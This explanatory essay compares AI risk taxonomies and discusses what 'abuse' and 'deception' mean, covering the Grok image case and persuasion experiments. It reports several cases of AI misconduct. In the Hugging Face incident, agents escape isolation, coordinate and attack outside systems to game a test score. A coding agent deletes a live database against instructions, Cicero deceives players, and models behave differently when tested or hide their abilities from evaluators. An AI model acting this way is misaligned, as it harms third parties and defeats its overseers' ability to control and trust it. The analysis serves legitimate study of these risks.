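Critch and Russell also describe a case of diffused responsibility with a much worse outcome. Companies adopt software that automates management, and the most automated ones work faster and sell at lower prices, so the rest must automate too or close. Automated companies prefer to trade with each other because human partners are slow. Eventually mines, factories and transport firms form what they call a "production web", which supplies its own needs and no longer has any commercial reason to look after people. It uses up farmland, water and oxygen, and humanity may die out. The story is not a forecast, and it assumes that governments never regain control. It does show that an existential risk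 could be structural, caused by neither a terrorist nor any one faulty machine.

The scheme has trouble with ordinary misuse, since every type after the first depends on what the technology's creators expected or intended. Suppose a fraudster uses a general-purpose chatbot to write phishing emails. The chatbot's maker intended no harm, so the harm would be classified as type 2, 3 or 4, depending on what the maker foresaw. The drone example has the same problem, because the designers of the delivery software did not intend the drones to carry explosives. The classification works only if "creators" includes anyone who adapts a system for a new purpose.

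It can also be hard to establish what a company expected. A company that foresaw the harm has an incentive to say it was surprised. In the story about willful indifference, worried employees bring in an outside auditor, who finds no fault because nobody can work out what the software is doing. Anyone honestly entering that case in a database would probably have to record it as "worse than expected".

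### Causes that feed one another

Hendrycks and colleagues limit their scheme to catastrophic risks, and they match each of four sources to a kind of cause:

- Malicious use (intentional): people use AI for bioterrorism, release uncontrolled AI agents on purpose, or spread propaganda and carry out mass surveillance.
- AI race (structural): competition pushes countries and companies to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control to them, for example in autonomous weapons or the replacement of workers.
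- Organizational risks (accidental): a developer leaks a dangerous model, lets someone steal it, neglects safety research or suppresses its employees' concerns.
- Rogue AIs (internal): a system pursues a flawed goal, its goals change over time, or it seeks power because power would help it reach some other goal.

Hendrycks and colleagues differ from Zwetsloot and Dafoe mainly in splitting accidents between those caused by the organisation and those caused by the AI system. They compare organisational risks to Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and recommend audits and a better safety culture. They think keeping control of AI depends more on technical research.

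One example of an internal cause is "proxy gaming", in which a system does well on a measurable stand-in for what people want without achieving the thing itself. A 2019 study found this in software used to identify patients who needed extra care. The software treated past healthcare costs as a sign of how ill someone was, but more money had been spent on white patients than on black patients with the same needs. As a result, it picked out fewer than half as many black patients as it should have.

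Hendrycks and colleagues discuss the billing-based risk score in their chapter on rogue AIs, although most people would look for it under discrimination. The placement makes sense if we sort harms strictly by mechanism. It gives bias researchers and control researchers a reason to read each other's work, but it is not evidence that such errors grow into catastrophes.

The four sources also interact. In one of their scenarios, competition leads a company to spend less on information security, one of its models leaks, and someone with harmful aims gets hold of it. This chain of events involves a race, an organisational failure and malicious use, and breaking it at any point would avert the harm.

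### The International AI Safety Report

The most widely backed scheme of this kind is in the International AI Safety Report 2026, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many different tasks, and divides the risks in three:

- Malicious use: criminal activity with AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
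- Malfunctions: unreliability, such as invented facts and faulty code, and loss of control.
- Systemic risks: effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

These categories largely match misuse, accident and structure. "Systemic" here refers to risks from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy, which is slightly wider than structural risk. For example, it includes automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without checking it properly, which Bengio and colleagues list under human autonomy. This habit of mind could develop without any change in incentives or markets.

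The EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" without reference to cause. A terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen would therefore be a systemic risk under the Act, whereas Bengio and colleagues would classify it as malicious use.

The malfunction category again shows that a harm's cause does not determine its size. It includes both a chatbot inventing a court case and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

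The list omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition covered. Bengio writes that after extensive consultation the team narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The stated reason is that policymakers most need help where scientific understanding is most limited. The new edition is also meant to complement assessments of broader concerns, such as the work of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

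This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but the list is easy to mistake for a complete taxonomy of AI risk. Bias would fit under malfunctions when nobody intends it. Bengio and colleagues left it out because of the scope they chose, and they do not say that it has become less serious. Anyone who treats the list as complete will miss several harms that people are already suffering.

### What the incident records show

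Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google made one of the first systematic studies of how people misuse generative AI in practice. They collected media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024, using keyword searches and a tool that monitors news and social media. Two of them read each report independently and settled disagreements by discussion. After removing duplicates and irrelevant reports, they had 191 cases.

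In nearly nine out of ten cases, people exploited what the systems could already do, which usually took little technical skill. The most common tactic was impersonating a real person, followed by creating fake online personas. The most common goal was to influence public opinion (27% of cases), followed by making money from products and services (21%), fraud (18%) and harassment (6%). Most attacks on the AI systems themselves were demonstrations by researchers. Marchal and colleagues found only two outside research, one of which was a tool that lets artists alter their images to damage any model trained on them without permission.

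People who disagree about copyright will also disagree about whether that tool is misuse. Marchal and colleagues include it because they count attacks on AI systems as misuse, along with any deliberate use that "may cause downstream harm". Their cases also include two activist groups that recreated the voices of school-shooting victims to lobby the US Congress on gun violence. They would have counted fewer cases under a stricter definition.

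The study is best read as a record of an earlier period. It recorded hardly any cyberattacks, but by February 2026 Bengio and colleagues were reporting that criminals and state-associated groups were actively using general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. The sample also overrepresents cases that journalists notice, so a deepfake of a politician is more likely to appear than a small private fraud.

More recent figures come from the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers media reports and classifies them automatically. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a survey from an international body based in Beijing that sorts risks into five areas by their impact, gives these totals:

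| Period | Records of incidents and hazards | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 2,700 | about 225 |
| 2025 | about 4,600 | about 380 |
| January to August 2026 | more than 4,600 | more than 575 |

The monthly average in 2026 was therefore about two and a half times that of 2024, but this does not mean that the damage done by AI grew as much. The World Internet Conference warns that growth in records is not the same as growth in incidents, because media coverage, reporting biases and changes in how the monitor collects its data can all affect the totals. The totals also include hazards.

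Neither Marchal and colleagues nor the World Internet Conference shows how harms divide by cause. Marchal and colleagues looked only for misuse, so they cannot compare its frequency with that of malfunction. The World Internet Conference calls misuse particularly prominent, but it breaks the OECD records down by type of harm, such as physical injury or economic loss, rather than by cause. Structural harms are probably the most undercounted, because gradual changes, such as those in the job market, rarely produce a news story about a single event.

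### The break-in at Hugging Face

An event in July 2026 is a hard test for all these schemes. OpenAI was evaluating how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models worked as agents, taking many steps on a computer without a person approving each one, and were operating under reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

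OpenAI invited outside researchers from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a way to communicate and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a flaw in the test. They worked together on ways to get a passing score anyway, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked. The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks but still joined in.

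These findings have some limits. OpenAI chose which dates METR examined and could remove non-public information, although METR says that nothing important to the conclusions was removed except where the text notes it. METR also relied heavily on AI tools, which it describes as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

The break-in does not fit the definition of misuse. OpenAI set its agents to attack test targets, and Hugging Face was not one of them, so no person was using AI to harm the company. Even if the agents themselves attacked it on purpose, the usual remedies for misuse would not apply, because there is no malicious customer to ban or prosecute.

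Malfunction fits better, since the agents acted outside what their makers intended and no person meant any harm, though the word sounds odd for hundreds of agents that worked together effectively for days. The World Internet Conference mentions two simpler cases. In July 2025, an agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause changes. In three incidents at Anthropic, staff had set up test environments incorrectly, which let models reach outside systems. At OpenAI, by contrast, the models circumvented controls that were in place. "Proxy gaming" describes this more precisely than "malfunction", because a passing score was supposed to show hacking skill and the agents pursued the score itself.

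The break-in looks like a temporary escape that falls short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. In the Fortune article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) writes that the agents escaped OpenAI's control, and they evidently did for several days. But the definition also requires that there be no clear way to regain control, and the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July.

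The Hugging Face attack makes one statement by Bengio and colleagues look dated. They wrote of loss of control that "current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks", relying on evidence published before December 2025, at least seven months before the attack. The attack does not prove them wrong, because the agents were apparently after a test score and METR does not describe an attempt to escape human control for good. But the agents got past their isolation and coordinated on a scale that nobody had planned for, so the statement is best read as a judgment about the systems of 2025. In a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot".

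The remaining possible cause is negligence by the developer. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The court has not yet ruled. Reduced safeguards may suggest negligence, but a test of dangerous abilities may need them, because testers learn little about how well a model can attack if it refuses to try. METR did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to fix the problem.

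A harm can involve both negligence and malfunction, because negligence is a judgment about fault and malfunction describes how the harm happened. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* argued over this. One took the post to mean that much of the existential risk from AI might come from negligence, which would fall between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He seems to be right about how people use the word, but "accident" doesn't help a court much as a label, because it covers both blameless and blameworthy failures.

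Critch and Russell's scheme sorts harms by accountability, but it has no separate type for a developer that failed to foresee what it should have foreseen. Applying it to an event of this size would make the break-in "worse than expected" if OpenAI did not foresee a substantial risk, and "willful indifference" if OpenAI foresaw one and went ahead. California alleges that the attack was foreseeable, which could be true even if nobody at the company foresaw it.

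## What the word abuse means in debates about AI

The word "abuse" has at least six senses in writing about AI, which differ in who does the wrong and who or what suffers it. Someone who complains of "AI abuse" may be blaming a careless employer, a fraudster, a hacker, a government or a person who torments a chatbot. Two people can therefore agree that abuse has happened and still disagree about who should put it right.

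### Designers who automate carelessly

One sense is much older than chatbots. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, studied how people work with automated machinery, and they distinguished four things:

- Use: operators choose to switch the automation on or off.
- Misuse: operators rely on it too much, so they stop monitoring it properly or make biased decisions.
- Disuse: operators neglect it or use it too little.
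- Abuse: designers and managers automate a task "without due regard for the consequences for human performance".

After abuse of this kind, the operator's job tends to consist of whatever the machine leaves over. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can push operators into misuse and disuse, and false alarms show how. Suppose a hospital installs software that warns nurses of a dangerous infection. One patient in 1,000 has the infection. The software catches every case, but it also gives a warning for 5% of the patients who are well. For every 1,000 patients, the nurses get:

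true alarms = 1

false alarms = 999 × 0.05 ≈ 50

About 98% of the alarms are false, so the nurses will probably learn to ignore them all, including the true ones. According to Parasuraman and Riley, this often happens because whoever set the alarm's sensitivity didn't consider how rare the condition was. Investigators who looked only at the nurse who ignored a true alarm would miss the decision about sensitivity that caused the problem.

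These terms are confusing for a modern reader. A doctor who carelessly trusts a chatbot has misused it in the 1997 sense, but not in Anderljung and Hazell's, which requires harmful intent. Under the 1997 definitions, operators misused machines and designers abused them, whereas today people usually accuse users of both.

### A synonym for misuse

Many writers use "abuse" and "misuse" interchangeably. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) do so on purpose in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, which advises developers to list a system's "misuse cases" or "abuse cases" at every major stage of its life. Both terms mean ways an attacker or an ordinary user could misuse the system, maliciously or by accident.

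Including accidents makes sense for an engineer, because one safeguard often deals with both accidents and deliberate abuse. A program that accepts only dates in a date field will reject both a hacker's command and a clerk's typing error. Intent matters much more to someone deciding whether to ban the user. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that other sources define the terms more narrowly, and they let teams use separate words for accidents as long as the teams consider both.

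*GenAI Against Humanity* (Ferrara, 2024) also uses "abuse" and "misuse" interchangeably, with less explanation. It offers a taxonomy of generative AI "abuse" and describes it as covering misuse by malicious actors, but some of its examples have no obvious malicious actor. In one, someone asks a model for natural remedies for a heart condition and gets suggestions that may be harmful or useless. In another, someone asks about different cultures and gets stereotypes because the developer did not tune the model properly. In the heart condition example, the person asking is the likely victim, and the developer is probably the one at fault, if anyone is.

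### Attacks on the AI system itself

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "malicious use", which means deliberately causing harm with AI, from "malicious abuse", which means exploiting the AI system itself. The study, written mostly by researchers at Google, credits both concepts to Brundage and colleagues.

Having an AI assistant write phishing emails is malicious use, while questioning a hospital's AI to find out whose private records it was trained on is malicious abuse. The defences differ because the hospital needs to secure its model, whereas the people targeted by the emails need protection from a model that is working properly. One person can do both, for example by tricking a chatbot into dropping its safety rules and then having it write the emails.

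Gabriel and colleagues do not use this distinction consistently. A few pages later they describe attacks on AI systems as a form of misuse, and they also mention child sexual abuse material, where the victim of the abuse is a child. Barrett and colleagues make the same distinction much more clearly, without a second term. They tell developers to ask whether each misuse case is a way to attack the AI system or a way to use the system to attack someone or something else.

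### Abuse of people, of power and of AI

In everyday speech, abuse is often something that one person does to another. Image-based sexual abuse, for example, means making or sharing sexual images of people without their consent. Generative AI has made this possible without a real sexual photograph, but the person in the picture is still recognisable and can suffer. Ferrara calls non-consensual deepfake pornography abuse. Gabriel and colleagues warned in 2024 that people could use AI to remove the clothes from existing photographs, and they call this misuse. Both terms are right, because the user misuses the software and abuses the person in the photograph.

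Abuse of power is different again, because the abuser may own the system and run it as its designers intended. Gabriel and colleagues fear that authoritarian governments could use AI assistants to link commercial data with illegally acquired data to track, manipulate and coerce their citizens. They also describe how a malicious company could nudge many people at once, since people who let an assistant help with their decisions give some influence to whoever controls it. This might be legal, might not break the terms of service and might be hard to recognise. A company that looks for abuse by checking for breaches of its terms is unlikely to find it.

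Finally, "abuse" can mean mistreating an AI system. In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end a conversation in rare cases when a user is persistently harmful or abusive. Anthropic presented this mainly as part of its research into whether AI models have welfare that deserves protection, and said it was highly uncertain about their moral status. We can call the user's behaviour abusive without settling that question, just as we can call a caller abusive for screaming obscenities at a recorded message.

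### How NIST changed its terms

Even specialists can use the word in more than one sense. In January 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a guide to attacks on AI systems and named four major types: evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse attacks. It described an abuse attack as inserting incorrect information into a source, such as a web page, that an AI then absorbs. An attacker might alter a genuine product page so that a shopping assistant recommends a fraudulent seller. The announcement also warned that chatbots might learn to use "abusive or racist language", in which case the abuse comes from the AI.

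The guide itself, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), defines abuse differently, as an attacker repurposing a generative AI system's intended use to achieve their own objectives. Its examples include promoting hate speech and creating malicious code. Under this definition, abuse is a goal, and planting false information is only one way to reach it. Someone who talks a chatbot past its safeguards and gets it to write a phishing email has committed abuse under the guide's definition but not under the announcement's, because they have not planted anything.

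The trade publication SC Media followed the guide and described abuse as using AI tools to produce malicious content. Someone who read only the announcement would have learned a different meaning of the term.

The guide's categories also overlap. Vassilev and colleagues list false summaries of documents under both abuse and integrity violations, which are attacks that make a system untrustworthy. They classify as abuse a well-known experiment in which researchers got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, though it would fit just as well under integrity.

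The next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), replaces the category of abuse with "misuse enablement", which means deliberately getting round the technical restrictions a system's owner has placed on its use. It now classes planted information under integrity attacks. When NIST announced this edition in March 2025, it listed "misuse attacks" where the earlier announcement had listed abuse attacks, and it did not explain the change. "Abuse" is still one of the edition's keywords.

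| Text | Term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, January 2024 | Abuse attack | Planting incorrect information in a source that an AI absorbs |
| Guide, January 2024 | Abuse violation | Turning a generative AI system to the attacker's own purposes |
| Guide, March 2025 | Misuse enablement | Getting round the owner's technical restrictions |

The new wording is an improvement in one respect, because separating the two kinds of case makes it easier to see whom to protect. When a third party plants harmful content in a source, the user is often the victim, as Vassilev and colleagues explain in the 2025 edition. In misuse enablement, the user is usually the attacker.

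But misuse enablement depends on what the owner forbids. If a company does not restrict a harmful use, its customers have nothing to get round, so the category does not apply however much damage they do. That is reasonable in a security manual, which is about breaking defences, but it would be a poor general definition of wrongdoing with AI, as the Grok case shows.

### The Grok images

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, alter photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or less, according to Reuters and the BBC. Some of the images showed children. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph with a short request, and Grok would post the altered version publicly in the same thread. Elon Musk's company xAI developed Grok and owned X.

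X first warned users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January it limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that this restriction applied to subscribers too.

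Regulators focused on the company. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. It said the images of adults might amount to "intimate image abuse" and those of children to "child sexual abuse material". California's attorney general announced an investigation into xAI on 14 January. On 26 January the European Commission began examining whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok's features in the EU.

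Each sense of "abuse" gives a different account of who was responsible:

| Sense of "abuse" | How it applies to the Grok images | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|
| Careless automation | The company put an image editor within reach of strangers' photographs, apparently with too little regard for the people in them | Company |
| Misuse | Users set out to sexualise or humiliate people | Users |
| Attack on the AI system | Applies only where users tricked Grok past a safeguard | Users, and the company if the safeguard was weak |
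| Mistreatment of people | Users asked for the images, and the company's tool made and published them | Both |
| Abuse of power | The company controlled both the tool and the network, and let the practice go on | Company |
| Mistreatment of AI | Users sent Grok degrading requests, but the known victims were people | Users, if anyone |

Some of these fit better than others. Parasuraman and Riley wrote about people who operate machines, and the women in the photographs were not operators, so "careless automation" fits only if it is extended to bystanders. "Abuse of power" is the most debatable, because a company can be slow or negligent without abusing its position.

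The 2025 definition of misuse enablement fits the Grok case badly. Many of the requests were simple and direct, and Grok carried them out. Where there was no technical restriction to circumvent, no attack took place under this definition, even though the lack of a restriction was a large part of what people criticized the company for.

### Does the word hide design choices?

There is an argument that talk of "abuse" protects companies. It has three premises and a conclusion:

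1. To say that someone abused a system suggests that the system was sound and the user was at fault.
2. People who think the user was at fault look for remedies aimed at users, such as bans and prosecutions.
3. Some harms depend heavily on design choices that the company could have made differently.
4. Calling such a harm "abuse of the system" therefore makes people more likely to overlook the design.

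Premise 1 is true of much current usage. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, write that people can abuse AI systems to further criminal activities, but they use a different expression for systems "deliberately built to behave unethically". In their usage, the abuser is someone other than the builder. The premise is not true of the 1997 sense, in which the designers and managers are the abusers.

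Premise 2 is the weakest because it is a psychological claim that none of these works tests. The order of events at X is only weak evidence for it. Users were warned before the tool was changed, which fits the premise, but a company under criticism has good reasons to blame its users whatever vocabulary is available.

The Grok case supports premise 3 well. People have faked photographs for decades, but Grok required no skill and published the result where the victim's friends could see it. Within a few weeks, X announced a restriction without withdrawing Grok, which suggests that a different design had been possible from the start.

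The conclusion is therefore plausible for Grok, but it is unknown how much the word itself contributes. The conclusion also does not excuse users, who do wrong when they ask for a sexual image of a stranger, even if the software makes it easy.

The word can have the opposite effect when its object is a person. If we say that someone used AI to abuse a woman, it is natural to ask what happened to her and who contributed, and the answer can include the company that made and published the image. Child-protection organisations replaced "child pornography" with "child sexual abuse material" for a similar reason. They thought the older term disguised what someone had done to the child.

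Ofcom used the language of abuse when it investigated X, but it could have investigated the platform under any description of the images, because Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to protect their users from illegal content. Wording that centres on the victim allows for the company's responsibility without establishing it, and can lead people to look no further than the individual who asked for the picture.

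### Is context enough?

A sceptic could reply that this discussion is unnecessary because readers already understand the word. Nobody who reads "child sexual abuse material" thinks of a hacked chatbot, and an engineer who finds "abuse case" in a security manual knows what to do. Barrett and colleagues define the term before they use it in their instructions. Gabriel and colleagues use "abuse" in more than one sense in a single chapter, which is still easy to follow.

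Readers can usually tell from context what "abuse" means in a single sentence. Context helps less when the term is repeated without its definition, as happened with NIST's announcement and its guide, or when incidents are added up. A count of "AI abuse incidents" could include stolen training data, deepfake pornography and police surveillance, and readers couldn't tell which from the number alone.

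People can agree on what "abuse" refers to and still disagree about who is to blame. Everyone who followed the Grok case understood the word, but they disputed whether X had done enough to prevent the abuse. The simplest way to make the word clear is to name both the abuser and the victim. For example, "users abused Grok" leaves out the women, so it is clearer to write "users abused women with a tool that X provided."

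## Where deception belongs

When deception involves AI, the deceiver can be hard to identify. It may be a criminal who uses the software or the company that designed it, and some researchers argue that it can be the software itself. Partly for this reason, published taxonomies put deception in very different categories, from ordinary fraud to threats to humanity's survival.

### Does deception require intent?

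On the traditional account, deception involves a goal of producing a false belief. Lying is one form of it, in which you say something you believe is false because you intend your listener to believe it. This account works well for people but is hard to apply to AI, because philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a chatbot believes or intends anything.

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) gives a functional definition of deception, based on what a system does, that does not require the system to have a mind. It defines deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs in others" as a means to some outcome other than saying what is true. "Systematic" rules out an occasional slip, and the requirement of another outcome rules out a system that aims at accuracy and sometimes misses.

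Biologists talk about animals in much the same way. A harmless hoverfly deceives birds with its wasp-like stripes, whether or not it intends to. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), bases its formal definition on research into such animal signals.

The two accounts differ on Cicero, an AI system that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, in which players make and break alliances. Meta wanted Cicero to be largely honest, so it trained the system on a "truthful" subset of its data and taught it to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make. Park and colleagues still found many deceptions in the game records. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they could attack.

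Under the functional definition, this is deception, because England's false belief helped Cicero win. Under the traditional one, we must first decide whether Cicero intended anything. Park and colleagues think there are good arguments that today's systems have beliefs and goals, since many philosophers identify such states by how they help produce behaviour. Others describe language models as playing roles, or as merely predicting the next word. Park and colleagues reply that even a role can be honest or deceptive, and that the harm to the person deceived is the same either way.

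If the definition of deception required regulators to prove intent, a company could answer almost any complaint by saying that its software has no intent. Under the functional definition, regulators can check whether users regularly end up with false beliefs and whether the system's training rewarded this.

A drawback of the functional definition, though, is its breadth. Park and colleagues count it as deception when a language model repeats a common myth, such as that cracking your knuckles may cause arthritis, because the model is imitating human text instead of aiming at truth. Yet they treat "confabulations", the facts that chatbots invent, as a problem of inaccuracy. This distinction is hard to defend. If training rewards answers that sound plausible, and a chatbot regularly invents court cases as a result, the definition seems to cover those inventions as well as the myth.

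The functional definition is probably better for deciding which systems to test and repair. It is a poor basis for blame, because "deceptive" in this sense does not imply guilt the way it does when applied to a person.

### Error, persuasion and manipulation

Suppose that a bank's chatbot discusses a savings account with a customer. It could go wrong, or influence the customer, in several ways:

- Error: the chatbot quotes last year's interest rate because nobody updated its information.
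- Deception: it regularly overstates the rate because its training rewarded sales.
- Persuasion: it gives the correct rate and explains why the account suits someone who rarely withdraws money.
- Manipulation: it detects that the customer is anxious about money and plays on the fear until they sign up.

Persuasion and manipulation differ in how they influence people. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process by deceiving them. In common use, manipulation is slightly broader than this. The anxious customer may not have heard any false statements, and Bengio and colleagues count emotional exploitation as manipulation.

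True statements can also deceive. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The participants did not know that a fifth of the books were sponsored. A chatbot could describe a sponsored book accurately and still leave the participant falsely believing that the recommendation was neutral.

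### Who deceives whom?

People use the phrase "AI deception" for at least three situations that have little in common apart from a false belief.

In one kind of deception, a person uses AI to deceive other people, as scammers did in the $25 million video-call fraud that Marchal and colleagues describe. The scammers are the deceivers under both definitions, because they had the intention and the software produced the faces and voices they asked for. Park and colleagues say that deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) are not cases of an AI system that has itself learned to deceive.

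This is misuse, and the defences are mostly traditional anti-fraud measures, such as calling a colleague back on a known number before sending money. The problem extends beyond companies. The World Internet Conference notes that since April 2025 the FBI has recorded campaigns in which attackers used AI-generated voices to impersonate senior US officials and get access to accounts, sensitive information or funds.

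A person can also supply the intention to deceive in writing. In the experiment *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the researchers instructed an AI adviser to argue for a given answer whether or not it was correct, and authorised it to lie. The plan came from the researchers, whether or not the adviser had intentions of its own.

In the second situation, a product misleads its users although nobody wants it to. Invented facts are the best-known example. Another is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whoever is talking to them. Park and colleagues also describe a model that gave a long explanation for choosing a suspect in a crime, when tests showed that the choice was based on the suspect's race. They also cite a study in which language models gave less accurate answers to users who appeared less educated, who may also be less able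 to spot the mistakes.

These are malfunctions if the product fails at something its makers were trying to achieve. "Design harm" fits better when the makers' choices make the result predictable. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like agreement, so some flattery is predictable. A company that knew this and kept the flattery because it brought customers back would be harder to excuse. If it deliberately hid paid promotion in the chatbot's advice, it would be closer to the scammers than to a careless engineer.

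In the third situation, a model misleads the people who build or test it. In an early example, researchers tested simple self-copying digital organisms to remove the variants that copied themselves fastest, and the organisms evolved to play dead during the test. The organisms did not understand the researchers, but the researchers still drew the wrong conclusion.

The same problem now affects the most capable models. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Recognising a test is deceptive, in the functional sense, only if the model behaves better in tests than elsewhere and so gives its developers a false picture. Volkswagen's cars did this with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them,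 though in that case people had designed the trick.

Researchers treat deception by a model as a warning sign of loss of control, because developers cannot correct faults that the model hides. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a model that deceived its evaluators would also make many other serious risks worse. For example, if a model hid its knowledge of biology during testing, its developer might release it without safeguards, and a terrorist might then discover that knowledge and use it in an attack. The attack would be misuse, although the test's failure to detect the knowledge had made it possible.

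### How the schemes file deception

Park and colleagues divide the risks of deception into malicious use, structural effects and loss of control, which roughly match these three situations. Broader taxonomies scatter them:

| Scheme | A person deceives with AI | A product misleads its users | A model misleads its evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Malicious use | Structural effects | Loss of control |
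| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Mostly malfunctions | Probably malfunctions, under loss of control |
| World Internet Conference | Misuse and crime, or information integrity | Information integrity, if false content spreads widely | Catastrophic and existential risks |

Bengio and colleagues place their chapter on "influence and manipulation" among the risks from malicious use. That suits a propaganda campaign, but the chapter also mentions sycophancy, which doesn't require anyone to act maliciously. An official who relied on the heading would look for someone to prosecute and find no one behind an ordinary flattering chatbot.

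The World Internet Conference names deception in its definition of catastrophic and existential risks, alongside loss of control and self-replication. But it classes impersonation and fraud as misuse, and its discussion of information integrity includes a deepfake video that falsely showed the Irish presidential candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the 2025 election. This is defensible, since the scheme sorts risks by impact and a fake video does not threaten human survival. However, someone who searched the survey for "deception" would miss most of the deception that has already hurt people.

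*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* makes the division explicit. It broadly accepts the categories of Park and colleagues but moves many of their malicious uses to "persuasion and manipulation" and treats the deception of evaluators separately. This helps test designers, because measuring whether a model can persuade a voter requires volunteers and a questionnaire, while finding out whether it hides its abilities requires comparing its behaviour under different conditions.

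Several AI companies publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The companies differ on whether to include persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI removed it from the categories that its Preparedness Framework tracks. It said it would deal with persuasion by other means, including its rules against using its products for political campaigning. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, out of concern that someone could misuse a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm. Harmful manipulation is also one of the four risks that companies following the EU's Code of Practice must always assess.

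The two companies disagreed about when to act on persuasion, though neither called it harmless. A company that tracks persuasion as an ability can delay or restrict a model's release because of it, whereas usage rules apply to customers who already have the model and work only if the company notices a breach. Which approach is better depends partly on how much a persuasive model can do in practice, which researchers have recently tested on a large scale.

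### Experiments on persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

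The human side was strong. It included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research on average and could win up to £1,000. It also included professional canvassers from a British fundraising company. The AI still did better than every group:

| Human persuaders | Average shift in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
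|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

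The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well.

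Participants were very bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that the other side had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, found that methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

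When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

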